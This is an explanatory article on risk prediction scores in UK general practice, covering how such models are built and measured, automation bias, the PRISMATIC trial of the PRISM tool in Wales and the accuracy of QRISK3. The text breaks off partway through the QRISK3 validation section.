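# Risk Scores and Algorithmic Triage in General Practice: Uses, Failures and Over-Reliance

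## What risk scores are and how general practices use them

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of the probability that a patient has a particular illness, or will suffer a particular event within a set time, such as an emergency hospital admission in the next year or a heart attack in the next ten. General practices in the United Kingdom use these scores to choose patients for preventive care and to help with decisions about treatment and referral. More recently, some have begun to use software to sort patients' requests. Most of the models use information that the practice already holds, so a computer can score thousands of patients overnight. Whether the scores improve care depends on what the model predicts, how accurate it is, and what people do with the results.

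### The practice and its list

A general practitioner (GP) is a family doctor, and a practice is the local organisation where GPs work with nurses, pharmacists and receptionists. Each patient registers with one practice, and a practice's registered patients are called its list. England had 63 million registered patients and 6,132 practices in October 2026, according to *Pressures in general practice* (2026), a running analysis by the BMA, the doctors' trade union. That is about 10,300 patients per practice. The BMA reports 2,137 patients for each full-time GP, so a list of 10,000 has between four and five full-time doctors.

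The NHS pays practices largely according to how many patients they have registered (£111.82 per patient for the average practice in 2024/25, reported Pulse, a magazine for GPs), and each practice is responsible for everyone on its list, whether or not they ever get in touch. Unlike a hospital, a practice therefore has a fixed list of named people, well and ill, that it can search. However, NHS England's *Patients Registered at a GP Practice Data Quality Statement* acknowledges that practices have more registered patients than the estimated population, a surplus known as list inflation or "ghost patients". If a model counts recent hospital visits, a patient who has moved abroad but is still on the list will appear to be very healthy.

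### From record to probability

When a GP diagnoses diabetes or prescribes a drug, the practice's software stores this as a code, alongside any notes the GP types. Risk models mostly read the codes, because a program can count them reliably. Suffolk and North East Essex Integrated Care Board's *Health Risk Screening Risk Strat GP Privacy Notice* (2025) lists typical inputs: age, gender, attendances and admissions at practice and hospital, and prescribed medications. A model that reads only codes will miss a diagnosis that appears in a hospital letter if nobody at the practice has coded it.

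Researchers build a model from past records in which the outcome, called the label, is already known. They fit the model by finding the weight for each item in the record that best reproduces the label. Rahimian, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the risk of emergency admission with machine learning*, used the linked records of 4.6 million adults from 389 English practices. They fitted their models to 3.75 million patients from 300 practices and kept back 0.88 million patients, from 89 practices in other regions, for testing. Testing on separate patients matters because a model can closely fit the data it was built on and still predict poorly for other people.

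The commonest form of model, logistic regression, works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the patient's risk, each x is an item from the record (1 for a previous admission, 0 for none), each b is its weight, and a is the starting point for a patient with none of the items. Adding a weight on the left-hand scale multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, the odds ratio. In *Depression predicts future emergency hospital admissions in primary care patients*, a study of people with long-term physical illness, the odds ratio for an emergency admission in the previous year was 3.38. If a patient's risk would otherwise be 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, a recent admission on the record makes the odds 3.38 to 9, a risk of 27%.

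The same researchers also tried a cruder method, giving each patient one point for each of five risk factors. The share of patients who had an emergency admission in the following year was 9.6% for those with no points, 8.0% with one, 17.9% with two, 24.7% with three, 28.6% with four and 30.8% with all five. Even this simple count is a risk score, but it hardly distinguishes among patients with the lowest totals or among those with the highest.

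Public Health Scotland calculates a national risk score called SPARRA from routine health records. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* describes the score as a number from 1 to 99 that estimates a person's chance of an emergency admission in the coming year. SPARRA's developers built the fourth version with machine learning on the records of about 4.8 million residents. This method is more flexible than a simple sum of weights, but it still uses coded history to produce a probability. A probability of 20% means that about 20 of every 100 people with similar records will have the outcome, but it does not identify which people they will be.

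### Three uses, and who sees the result

Risk stratification is the NHS term for sorting a practice's registered patients into groups by predicted risk. In case finding, the practice then chooses patients from the high-risk group and offers them care they have not asked for. Outside suppliers usually do the sorting. NHS England's *Integrated Care Boards (ICBs) and risk stratification* explains that ICBs, the regional bodies that plan and pay for NHS services, contract with approved suppliers for this work. The suppliers link GP records to hospital data on emergency attendances, admissions and mental health care, run the risk model, and send the details of high-risk patients back to the GP.

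In Kent, software routinely scores the patient list "without human intervention", according to Kent and Medway Integrated Care Board's *Risk stratification*. A mixed team of practice staff reviews the report, and the patient "might then be contacted". Access to patients' identities is deliberately limited. NHS Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB's *Risk Stratification* explains that the supplier produces scores without names and that practice staff can match a score to a named patient, but the board's own staff see only unidentifiable data, which they use to plan services. Patients are likely to learn they have been scored only if the practice contacts them.

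Most people on the list will not be contacted. Because the process analyses some patients' data without leading to any care for them, NHS England classes it as a purpose beyond individual care, and by law each board needs special permission to set aside the duty of confidentiality.

The case for scoring patients is that emergency admissions are concentrated in a small group. Around half of the 5.3 million emergency admissions in England in 2012–13 came from 5% of the population, and perhaps one in five was avoidable, according to figures in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*. Between 2014 and 2017 the NHS in England put more than £480 million into a scheme that encouraged practices to find and support high-risk patients, according to *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* (Kingston, Snooks and colleagues, 2025), which describes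 the value of the policy as still unclear. In an earlier trial in Wales by the same researchers, emergency admissions rose after GPs received scores from a tool called PRISM. The case for scoring also has two gaps that are apparent without a trial. First, the 5% were identified after the year ended, but a practice needs their names at the start. Second, a GP may be unable to lower a high risk. For example, a patient in the last months of life may be very likely to go into hospital, and a phone call from the practice may not change that.

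A GP can also use a score during a consultation to help make a particular decision, such as whether to offer a drug that lowers cholesterol. The GP calculates the patient's risk of a heart attack in the next ten years and can show the patient the result. The GP can also check the score with the patient, who may mention a family history that nobody has coded or say that she has given up smoking. The same formula can be used in searches across a practice's records. *Risk stratification*, a notice to patients from Handsworth Medical Practice in Birmingham, gives ten-year heart attack risk as an example of what the practice's searches calculate.

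Triage means deciding how urgently, and by whom, a patient who has asked for help should be seen. Since October 2025, practices in England have had to keep online request forms open from 8am to 6.30pm for routine matters. The BMA reports that patients sent 9.9 million submissions in March 2026 and again in June, or about 1,600 per practice each month. Wessex LMCs' *NHS England General Practice Data* gives a combined total of 40.8 million calls and online requests for January 2026, 12.3 million of which arrived between 8am and 10am. English general practices are now starting to use AI triage tools, which read the patient's message and suggest how urgent it is.

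Triage tools use different information from the other two uses. They work mainly from what the patient has written that morning, perhaps badly, and their output is often a category such as "same day" rather than a probability. Reception staff or a duty doctor see the category. The patient may see only the resulting appointment, but he knows that he asked for help and can ring again if he gets worse, whereas a patient ranked low by a risk model does not know that he was ranked.

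### Measuring how well a score works

The definitions will use an invented practice with 10,000 patients, of whom 500 will have an emergency admission this year (counting one admission each). A model gives every patient a risk score, and no score is higher than 50%. The practice flags the 200 patients who score 40% or more, and 90 of them have an admission.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome:

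90 / 200 = 45%

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags:

90 / 500 = 18%

A flagged patient is nine times as likely to have an emergency admission as the average patient at the practice, whose risk is 5%, so the model clearly identifies patients at higher risk. Yet 410 of the 500 admissions happen to patients outside the flagged group. A practice needs both figures to judge the tool, because it would overestimate the tool's ability to prevent a busy winter if it knew only the first, and undervalue the list of 200 flagged patients if it knew only the second.

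The threshold is the score at which the practice acts, here 40%. Moving it improves one measure and worsens the other, as a fuller breakdown of the same 10,000 patients shows.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients with an emergency admission | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| 10% to under 40% | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| 5% to under 10% | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| Under 5% | 8,000 | 180 | 2.25% |

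With the threshold at 10%, the practice flags 1,000 patients, of whom 250 have an emergency admission that year. Sensitivity rises to 50%, but positive predictive value drops to 25%, and the practice has five times as many patients to review. No threshold solves the problem, because the 8,000 patients with the lowest scores are each at small risk but together have twice as many admissions as the 200 with the highest.

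In *Improving event prediction using general practitioner clinical judgement in a digital risk stratification model*, Parry, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied 31,392 patients at six practices in Wolverhampton. Their software flagged the 3,968 patients who met at least one of seven criteria, including three or more long-term conditions, moderate or severe frailty, and residence in a nursing home. Over the next 30 days, 6.7% of flagged patients attended an emergency department, had an unplanned admission or died, compared with 1.9% of the rest. The flag's sensitivity was 34.1%, as 520 of the 789 patients who had such an event were not flagged.

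Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which compares every patient who had an admission with every patient who did not. It is the share of these pairs in which the patient with the admission had the higher score, with ties counting as half. The invented practice has 500 × 9,500 such pairs, or 4.75 million. Random guessing would give a c-statistic of 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The four bands in the table give about 0.75. If the practice knew only whether each patient was above 40%, most pairs would be ties and the figure would fall to 0.58, which is one reason to be careful when comparing a yes-or-no flag with a full score. *Predicting asthma-related crisis events using routine electronic healthcare data* reports that a review of 27 models for predicting emergency admissions found c-statistics from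 0.63 to 0.83.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a score is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients given a risk of 10% will have the outcome. Researchers check this by grouping patients by predicted risk and counting how many in each group had the outcome. In the table, the observed figure in each row falls inside the predicted band. A score is miscalibrated if predicted and observed risk differ systematically, either across all patients or in one group of them.

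A model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate risks. Suppose that a programming error doubles every score in the invented practice. No score was above 50%, so none now exceeds 100% or looks impossible. The patients stay in the same order, so the c-statistic does not change. But the 1,000 patients whose risk was between 5% and 10% now have scores between 10% and 20%. With a 10% threshold, the number of flagged patients rises from 1,000 to 2,000, and the positive predictive value falls from 25% to 16%. Doctors would also tell a patient with a risk of 6% that it is 12%.

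How much this error matters depends on how the score is used. A practice that has time to review 200 people and takes the 200 with the highest scores would call in the same people with or without the error. The error matters much more in the consulting room, where a decision depends on whether the patient's own risk is above or below a threshold. An error that affects only some patients, such as one ethnic group or age band, also changes the ranking, because those patients move past others with the same true risk. QRISK3, which English GPs use to estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, ranks patients well but gives some of them inaccurate risks.

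Even specialists confuse discrimination with calibration. The asthma study just mentioned calls its c-statistic of 0.72 a "level of calibration", but a c-statistic measures discrimination. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes Scotland's latest score, claims improvements in discrimination and calibration as separate results. A GP comparing tools should expect to see both.

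None of these measures determines where the threshold should be. When a practice searches its whole patient list, the threshold tends to depend on staff time, because four or five doctors can properly review 200 patients but perhaps not 2,000. In a consultation, it should depend on how much the treatment can help or harm a patient at that level of risk. In triage, it depends on how many urgent cases the practice is prepared to leave waiting to keep same-day appointments free. These are judgements about people and resources, even when the software supplier has set a default threshold.

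### Automation bias and under-reliance

People who use a model can add their own errors to the model's. One source of these errors is automation bias, the tendency to let a computer's output replace one's own checking and judgement. Researchers first described it in aviation, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the definition that became standard there, in which the computer's cue serves as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

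Over-reliance takes two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong computer advice, as when a GP stops a safe drug because of a mistaken alert. An omission error is failing to act because the computer gave no warning. Lyell and colleagues note that in some experiments people followed wrong advice even after looking at all the information that contradicted it, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing", so these errors are not simply a matter of laziness. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it makes the fault sound like one of attitude and so leads organisations to respond with training, which does not address all of the causes.

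A risk score can be accurate even if the predicted event does not happen. Of the 200 flagged patients in the invented practice, 110 had no emergency admission. The model had given the flagged group a risk of about 45%, which matches the 90 who were admitted. A GP who reviewed one of the 110 and found little to do has made no error. A commission error requires advice that the GP could have seen was faulty, followed by treatment that nobody would otherwise have started. For instance, a GP might treat a patient because of a high score based on another patient's diagnosis of heart failure. An admission outside the flagged group, of which there were 410, counts as an omission error only if the practice had a reason to worry, such as a daughter's phone call about her father's falls, and did not act because the patient's name was not on the report.

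Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means ignoring or giving too little weight to computer advice that would have improved a decision. For example, a GP might see a flagged patient's name, remember a cheerful man who came in about his knee, and close the report without noticing that he has been in hospital three times since. In a single case, this can be hard to distinguish from good judgement, because GPs often know things that aren't in the record. Finding out whether a doctor's overrides improve on the score requires counting the outcomes of many cases.

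When a practice uses a ranked list, the hardest error to guard against is overlooking a patient who is ranked too low. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites reports that automation bias is strongest when a system labels a case as normal. In a consultation, the GP may still notice that the patient looks ill, but a ranked list gives the GP no advice about the patients at the bottom. In the area of south-west England that BSW Together's *Health risk screening, risk stratification and you* describes, the supplier calculates a score for each patient but sends GPs red and amber alerts only for those who are potentially at high risk. GPs get no alert about the others, so nobody is in a position to notice if one of their scores is too low.

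The practice learns little from experience either. It can follow its 200 flagged patients and see how they fare. The other 410 admissions are spread among 9,800 people and happen about eight times a week. The practice hears of each one through a hospital discharge letter, which doesn't include a risk score.

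## PRISM in Wales: emergency admissions rose after GPs were given risk scores

A practice can't tell from its own experience whether a risk tool prevents admissions, so researchers have to compare many practices with and without one. A team led from Swansea University did this in south Wales in 2013 and 2014 in the PRISMATIC trial, which tested a tool called PRISM (Predictive Risk Stratification Model). Emergency admissions rose slightly, and so did NHS costs, although the researchers had expected admissions to fall. The trial is unusual because the comparison practices had no risk scores. In most comparative studies, according to Kingston and colleagues, researchers used a risk tool to choose the patients in both groups, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate.

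### The software and the payment

PRISM estimates each patient's risk of an emergency admission in the next 12 months. Its developers used the anonymised records of 300,000 people, a tenth of the Welsh population, and kept the 37 variables that best predicted admission. These are drawn from hospital and GP history and an index of local deprivation. The NHS Wales Informatics Service updated the scores every month, and GPs looked them up on a secure website separate from the practice's own records.

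By default, PRISM ranks each practice's patients by risk score and sorts them into four groups. Group 4 is the 0.5% with the highest scores, group 3 the next 4.5%, group 2 the next 15% and group 1 the remaining 80%. Because patients are ranked only against others at their own practice, the same score can put a patient in different groups at different practices. In the trial, group 4 included a patient with a score of 19% and group 3 included one with a score of 60%.

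The trial's protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model*, sets out the care each group needs in theory: individual case management for group 4, programmes for particular diseases for group 3, support for self-care for group 2 and prevention for group 1. The researchers did not require practices to follow this scheme and let each one decide what to do for high-risk patients. Each practice got a two-hour training session, a 25-page handbook, and access to a help desk and two local GPs who could advise on using the scores.

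At about the same time, the Welsh Government added tasks on avoiding admissions to the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which pays practices for completing set tasks. Evans, Dale and colleagues (2021) report in *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* that a practice had to list the 5% of its patients at increased risk, review a tenth of those and write a plan for each, and hold at least four meetings a year about them. A practice with 10,000 patients would therefore list 500 and review 50, which matches the size of PRISM's group 4. The local health board encouraged practices to use PRISM for this work.

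### A trial with staggered starting dates

The researchers invited all 77 practices in one health board area, and 32 volunteered. They put these practices into 11 clusters and used random numbers to set the order in which the clusters would get PRISM.

The PRISM trial used a stepped-wedge design. Every practice started without the software and had it by the end, with the date of the switch chosen at random. On a chart of practices by month, the area showing those with PRISM grows in steps, which gives the design its name. In any month between the first switch and the last, researchers could compare practices that had PRISM with practices still waiting for it. If they had compared each practice only with its own past, a hard winter or an ageing population would have looked like an effect of the software.

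*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, the trial's main paper, covers 230,099 patients from February 2013 to September 2014. The researchers followed them through linked NHS records for at least four months before their practice got PRISM and up to 16 months afterwards. They analysed each practice by its planned starting date, even if training happened later.

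The trial tested the software and the paid reviews together, so it can't separate the effect of seeing a score from the effect of the review work. Practices received the QOF money throughout, but they did not have to identify or review high-risk patients until they had PRISM.

### Admissions, costs and other results

A few patients have so many admissions that they can dominate an average. To limit this, the researchers analysed the logarithm of one plus each patient's yearly rate (adding one because zero has no logarithm). They also reported differences in ordinary units. They adjusted both sets of differences for factors such as age, deprivation, season and trend where these were significant. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data if the statistical model is right.

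| Per patient per year | Without PRISM | With PRISM | Adjusted difference, ordinary units | Adjusted difference, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 0.16 | 0.17 | +0.005 | +0.011 (0.010 to 0.013) |
| Emergency department attendances | 0.36 | 0.36 | +0.006 | +0.030 (0.028 to 0.032) |
| Days in hospital | 0.79 | 0.73 | −0.010 | +0.029 (0.026 to 0.031) |
| Outpatient visits | 1.70 | 1.72 | +0.035 | +0.055 (0.051 to 0.058) |
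| Days with recorded GP activity | 14.10 | 14.08 | +0.139 | +0.011 (0.007 to 0.014) |
| NHS cost | £1,535 | £1,548 | +£76 (£46 to £106) | |

Published accounts give the rise in admissions as 1%, about 3%, and an increase from 4.7% to 7.1%. The 1% comes from the log scale, where a difference of 0.011 means that one plus the yearly admission rate rose by about 1%. The "about 3%" appears in a summary by the NIHR, the public body that funded the trial. It fits the ordinary scale, because 0.005 extra admissions per patient a year on top of 0.16 is a 3% increase. For the trial's average practice of about 7,200 patients, this would mean 36 more admissions a year on top of roughly 1,150.

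The NIHR summary also reports that 4.7% of patients had at least one emergency admission in the phase without PRISM and 7.1% in the phase with it. Longer follow-up probably accounts for much of this increase. The phases varied in length, and the first practices to switch had four months without PRISM and 16 months with it. Patients followed for longer have more time to go into hospital, so the share with an admission can rise when the yearly rate stays the same. The yearly rates, 0.16 and 0.17, were close. Follow-up may not explain the whole increase, though. In group 4 the share rose from 44.7% to 55.4%, with an odds ratio of 1.71 (1.40 to 2.08). The two percentages alone would give 1.54, so the difference remained after the researchers' adjustments.

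The trial's main paper puts the cost at £76 per patient per year. Kingston and colleagues later gave £72, citing the same paper without explaining the change. The difference is unimportant because £72 is well inside the confidence interval, but £76 is the figure backed by a published analysis. Almost none of that cost came from the software, which cost about £800 per practice in the first year, including staff time.

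Death rates were similar in the two phases, at 9.25 and 9.58 per 1,000 patients per year. The researchers sent questionnaires to a sample of patients, weighted towards those at high risk, and 45% replied. Overall quality of life scores were almost identical (difference −0.0002, confidence interval −0.008 to 0.004). Satisfaction with care was slightly lower with PRISM, by 0.074 points (0.015 to 0.133). Mental health scores were 0.72 points lower, though the confidence interval just includes zero.

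The researchers report better physical health with PRISM, by 1.5 points (0.8 to 2.2). This is hard to interpret because, in their table, the lowest-risk patients, whose average age was 37, have the worst physical scores and the highest-risk patients have the best. The opposite would be expected, so the scores treated as better may actually indicate worse health.

### Accurate scores, briefly used

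Emergency admissions rose even though PRISM ranked patients about as well as similar tools, with a c-statistic of 0.749 in 51,600 patients. Before practices had access to the scores, patients in group 4 had 3.48 emergency admissions a year and patients in group 1 had 0.06. The model's predictions were too low for patients at higher risk and too high for those at the lowest risk, but this miscalibration did not change who was in the top 0.5%.

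At the rates recorded without PRISM, group 4, the highest-risk group, accounted for only about 11% of all emergency admissions. If one in five of those was avoidable, reviewing these patients could have cut total admissions by about 2% at most, and only if practices had something effective to offer them.

Evans and colleagues interviewed 18 GPs and four practice managers at 18 of the trial's practices three to six months after the practices received PRISM, and interviewed most of them again at the end of the trial. Most said community health and social services were too limited to support the patients they had reviewed. One GP reported almost no response from district nurses. The health service had planned to give practices more access to community teams during the trial, but this did not happen.

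Most of the 22 had used PRISM on fewer than 0.5% of their patients, over a few weeks, mainly to earn the QOF payment. Typically someone printed the names in the top group and the doctors discussed them at a meeting, or split them between themselves if the deadline was close. By the second round of interviews, only two practices were still using PRISM after sending in their QOF reports. According to login records, 58 staff across the 32 practices registered, and they logged in 260 times in total, or about eight times per practice.

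The changes to care were small. Some patients got a home visit or a change of medication. One practice prepared packs of emergency drugs for patients to use at weekends, and a few practices added a warning to patients' records so that receptionists would offer an early appointment. The doctors already knew most of the people on the list, though a few names surprised them. Some doctors thought they could do more for patients at medium risk, who were not yet receiving all the help available.

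Hardly any interviewees thought PRISM had raised or lowered admissions. No one could have expected them to notice the increase, because 36 extra admissions a year is one every ten days, at a practice that already has about three emergency admissions a day.

### Regression to the mean

Two GPs who had focused on patients with frequent emergency department visits told Evans and colleagues that those patients had since used emergency services less. The GPs may have helped, but the visits would probably have fallen anyway because of regression to the mean. People chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time, since chance contributed to the first result and is unlikely to contribute as much again.

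Suppose 1,000 patients all have the same risk of emergency admission, an average of one every two years. By chance alone, about 90 of them will have two or more admissions this year, for a total of 197. If a practice gives these 90 patients extra care that has no effect, they will have about 45 admissions next year, and the practice will believe it prevented about 150.

Real patients differ in their underlying risk, so the fall is usually smaller than this. Illness also comes in bad spells, and patients tend to enter a programme during one. Choosing patients with a model does not solve the problem. PRISM counts past hospital use, so its top group includes people who have just had an unusually bad year as well as people who are always at high risk. A comparison group chosen in the same way solves it. Admissions will fall in that group too, so only the difference between the groups can be credited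 to the extra care.

PRISMATIC's figures show how easily a before-and-after study could have been misleading. In group 4, the highest-risk patients, unadjusted emergency admissions were 5% lower with PRISM than without it, emergency department visits were 6% lower and days in hospital were 12% lower. A health board that looked only at these patients could have announced a success. Unadjusted admissions rose in the low-risk groups, 1 and 2, where some healthy people become ill over time. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern across the four groups even if PRISM had no effect, but would not by itself change the total for all patients.

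### Why admissions might have risen

The shortage of community services can explain why admissions did not fall, but it does not explain why they rose, because the shortage existed before PRISM.

The trial's researchers suggest that PRISM and the QOF payment alerted staff to unmet needs and lowered their threshold for sending patients to hospital. The interviews give some support for this. One GP said the practice had called patients in to write care plans, and "we ended up admitting them because we'd seen them and they looked unwell". Some of those admissions may have been good care. A patient with untreated heart failure might be better off in hospital, but her admission would still count as a bad result in the trial. However, deaths did not fall, as they might have if this had happened often.

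This explanation predicts that the increase should be largest among the patients whom practices reviewed. Whether it was depends on the scale.

| Risk group | Patients | Admissions per year, without and with PRISM | Adjusted difference, ordinary units | Adjusted difference, log scale | Adjusted cost difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 182,955 | 0.06, 0.07 | +0.002 | +0.006 (0.005 to 0.007) | +£61 (£38 to £84) |
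| 2 | 34,311 | 0.29, 0.37 | +0.053 | +0.026 (0.021 to 0.031) | +£137 (£22 to £252) |
| 3 | 10,292 | 1.07, 1.05 | −0.035 | +0.061 (0.045 to 0.076) | +£134 (−£210 to £477) |
| 4 (highest) | 1,129 | 3.48, 3.30 | −0.063 | +0.110 (0.040 to 0.179) | +£908 (−£810 to £2,625) |

In the summary of the trial's full report, Snooks (2018) describes the increase in admissions as present at all levels of risk. That is true on the log scale, where the increase was steepest in group 4, but in ordinary units groups 3 and 4 had slightly fewer admissions. Both results can be correct, because a log scale gives far more weight to a patient going from no admissions to one than to a patient going from ten to nine. Perhaps more high-risk patients had at least one admission, while fewer had a great many.

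The costs are harder to reconcile with the idea that reviews led to admissions. An extra £76 for every patient in the trial adds up to about £17.5 million a year. If the 1,129 patients in group 4 had accounted for all of that, each would have cost an extra £15,500, roughly doubling what the NHS already spent on them. Their estimated increase was £908 each, and the true figure could have been zero. About 60% of the extra cost came from group 1, the 80% of patients whom practices had the least reason to look up.

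PRISM could have affected those patients indirectly. Evans and colleagues suggest that GPs may have had less time for everyone else, some of whom then needed emergency care. But recorded GP activity rose a little in groups 1 and 2 and fell in groups 3 and 4, the opposite of what this explanation requires. GPs might also have become more cautious with all their patients after thinking about risk, but eight logins per practice seem few to have caused such a broad change. It is also unlikely that many patients sought help because they had learned they were at high risk, since GPs generally didn't tell them their scores.

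Chance and the passage of time remain as possible explanations. The confidence intervals make chance look very unlikely, but they depend on the statistical model, and the study had only 11 clusters with which to separate the effect of PRISM from changes over time. Months with PRISM came later, on average, than months without it. The researchers followed the people registered at the start and did not add new patients, so everyone in the study was getting older. They adjusted for age, season and trend, and the result depends on how good those adjustments were.

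The log scale is another problem, because it can give a higher figure for a longer period even when the admission rate is constant. Take 1,000 patients with a constant rate of 0.16 admissions a year. Over six months, 80 of them have one admission, which counts as a yearly rate of two for each, and the average of the logarithms for all 1,000 is 0.088. Over twelve months, 160 have one admission, each counting as a rate of one, and the average is 0.111. The difference of 0.023 is twice what the trial found. The researchers report that they allowed for the length of each phase. If that allowance was incomplete, part of the apparent rise in admissions would be an artefact. The cost result does not have this problem, because the £76 is not on a log scale.

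PRISMATIC is therefore good evidence that risk scores combined with paid reviews did not reduce admissions or costs across a practice's list within 16 months. It is weaker evidence that they caused an increase of the size reported, because nobody has explained how so little use of the software could have led to so much extra hospital care. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit for some of the reviewed patients, because it had only 1,129 people in the top risk group.

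### Wales stops and England carries on

Kingston and colleagues report that Wales halted its planned roll-out of admissions-risk tools because of the trial, and they estimate that halting it saves £220 million a year. That figure is close to the trial's £72 per person multiplied by Wales's population of roughly three million, so it appears to be a projection from the trial rather than a measured saving. They attribute most of the saving to avoided days in hospital, but in the trial average days in hospital rose only on the log scale.

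Over 95% of practices in England had already joined the £480 million Avoiding Unplanned Admissions service, and most used a risk tool to choose patients. The planned national evaluation never took place. PRISMATIC's data collection ended in September 2014, but its main paper did not appear until November 2018, after the English scheme had closed.

The NIHR summary cites an earlier warning, a 2015 discussion paper in which NHS England itself acknowledged that risk tools had modest accuracy and could widen health inequalities and increase costs. Studies of the care that followed a high score were also discouraging. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* cites a review of 36 case-management schemes for patients at risk of admission, which found a small improvement in satisfaction and no reduction in the use of services. It also cites a controlled study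 that found no evidence that patients benefited from the kind of team case management the English scheme required.

However, Kingston and colleagues mention an American study in which admissions fell gradually, particularly for conditions such as diabetes that good primary care can often control. If benefits take years to appear, a trial with at most 16 months of follow-up would miss them.

PRISMATIC 2, a study by many of the same researchers, examines whether the Welsh result also holds in England. The researchers can't randomise practices because the tools are already in use, so they planned an interrupted time-series analysis. For each of about 205 local NHS areas, they would plot monthly admissions from 2010 to 2021 and look for a change in level or direction at the date the area gained approval for a tool. Because these dates differ, a national event such as a bad flu season should not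 line up with all of them. The researchers also planned to repeat the analysis with data ending on 1 March 2020, to exclude the pandemic.

Login records from Wales show that approval is a weak proxy for use. A separate part of PRISMATIC 2 looks more closely at GPs' decisions by comparing patients whom GPs sent to hospital in the two years before and after approval, in about 30 areas that gained it in May or June 2014. If GPs lowered their threshold for sending patients to hospital, the patients they sent after approval should be less ill. The comparison group comes from about ten areas with much later approval or none. Most practices in those areas were probably also receiving the English payments for reviewing high-risk patients, so this comparison may help to separate the effect of the software from that of the payments, which PRISMATIC could not do. The team also planned to interview about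 48 staff and to ask patients whether they would want to know their score.

The study had £828,912 in funding and was due to finish in July 2025. PRIME Centre Wales' project page, *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, lists the study's outputs as "To follow".

In December 2023 NHS England announced another tool, which uses AI to identify people at risk of emergency admission in south-west England. Kingston and colleagues list it among recent initiatives, citing the announcement rather than an evaluation. PRISMATIC 2's national analysis can't show whether the tool reduces admissions, because the study's data end two years before the announcement.

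## QRISK3: good ranking, inaccurate risks for some patients

PRISM's inaccurate percentages mattered little because practices used only its ranking. QRISK3's percentages matter more because GPs compare them with a national threshold when deciding whether to offer a patient a daily tablet for life. Independent tests have found that QRISK3 ranks adults very well across the whole age range, but that its percentages are too high for many older people and many people with several illnesses.

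### From risk factors to a statin

QRISK3 estimates the chance that someone who has never had cardiovascular disease will develop it within ten years. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) counted any coronary heart disease, including angina, as well as ischaemic strokes (caused by a blocked artery) and transient ischaemic attacks (mini-strokes). The score therefore covers more than the risk of a heart attack or stroke, as people often describe it, and a new diagnosis of angina counts as much as a fatal heart attack.

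The score covers people aged 25 to 84 and has separate equations for women and men. Its inputs include age, ethnicity, local deprivation, smoking, blood pressure, body mass index, cholesterol, family history of early heart disease, and conditions such as diabetes, atrial fibrillation and kidney disease. QRISK3 also includes several factors missing from its predecessor, QRISK2, such as migraine, lupus, severe mental illness, and the use of corticosteroids or newer antipsychotic drugs.

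Hippisley-Cox and her co-authors fitted the equations to 7.89 million patients at 981 English practices and tested them on 2.67 million patients at 328 others. Fewer than 40% of the patients used for fitting had a cholesterol ratio recorded, and only about a quarter had complete data on cholesterol, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking. The researchers filled in the missing values with multiple imputation, which estimates each one several times from the rest of the data.

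QRISK3 is a survival model, which means that it uses the time until each patient's first event. It can therefore learn from patients who leave their practice before ten years have passed. The particular type, a Cox model, has this form:

risk = 1 − S₀^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

S₀ is the share of people with reference values for every risk factor who would still be free of the disease after ten years. The weights and risk factors combine into a hazard ratio, exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), which is the patient's rate of disease divided by the reference rate. Suppose that S₀ is 0.98, so the reference risk is 2%. A patient with a hazard ratio of 4 has a risk of 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. If she also smokes, and smoking multiplies her rate by 1.5, her hazard ratio is 6 and her risk is 11.4%. (These numbers are invented. The real equations also let the effect of some factors vary with age.)

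The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues treatment guidelines for the NHS, sets the threshold for offering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In 2014 it cut the threshold from a ten-year risk of 20% to 10%. *The implications of competing risks and direct treatment disutility in cardiovascular disease* (Guthrie, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) says this was because statins had become cheaper and the evidence for them had grown. At the 10% threshold, the invented patient would be offered a statin if she smoked but not if she didn't. Age affects the score so much that most people in the UK pass 10% by 65, whatever their other risk factors.

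In its current guideline, *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), NICE advises GPs not to use a risk tool for people already known to be at high risk, such as those with type 1 diabetes, familial hypercholesterolaemia (inherited high cholesterol) or signs of kidney disease on blood or urine tests. NICE's quality standard also excludes people who already have cardiovascular disease and everyone aged 85 or over. Type 1 diabetes and kidney disease are among QRISK3's inputs, so it can still produce a percentage for some of these patients, and GPs have to know whom to leave out.

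Pulse reported that practice software still lacked QRISK3 after NICE recommended it, and that some GPs might have to type patients' details into the online version. The older QRISK2 can underestimate risk in patients who have the conditions or take the drugs that QRISK3 added.

### Accuracy by age and illness

Guthrie and colleagues tested the published QRISK3 equations on 1,484,597 women and 1,420,176 men aged 25 to 84. Their practices used different software from the practices in the original study. When follow-up began, none of the patients had cardiovascular disease or had taken a statin. Follow-up began in 2004 or later and ended when a patient developed the disease, started a statin, died or left the practice, or in March 2016 at the latest. During follow-up, 42,451 women and 53,066 men developed cardiovascular disease.

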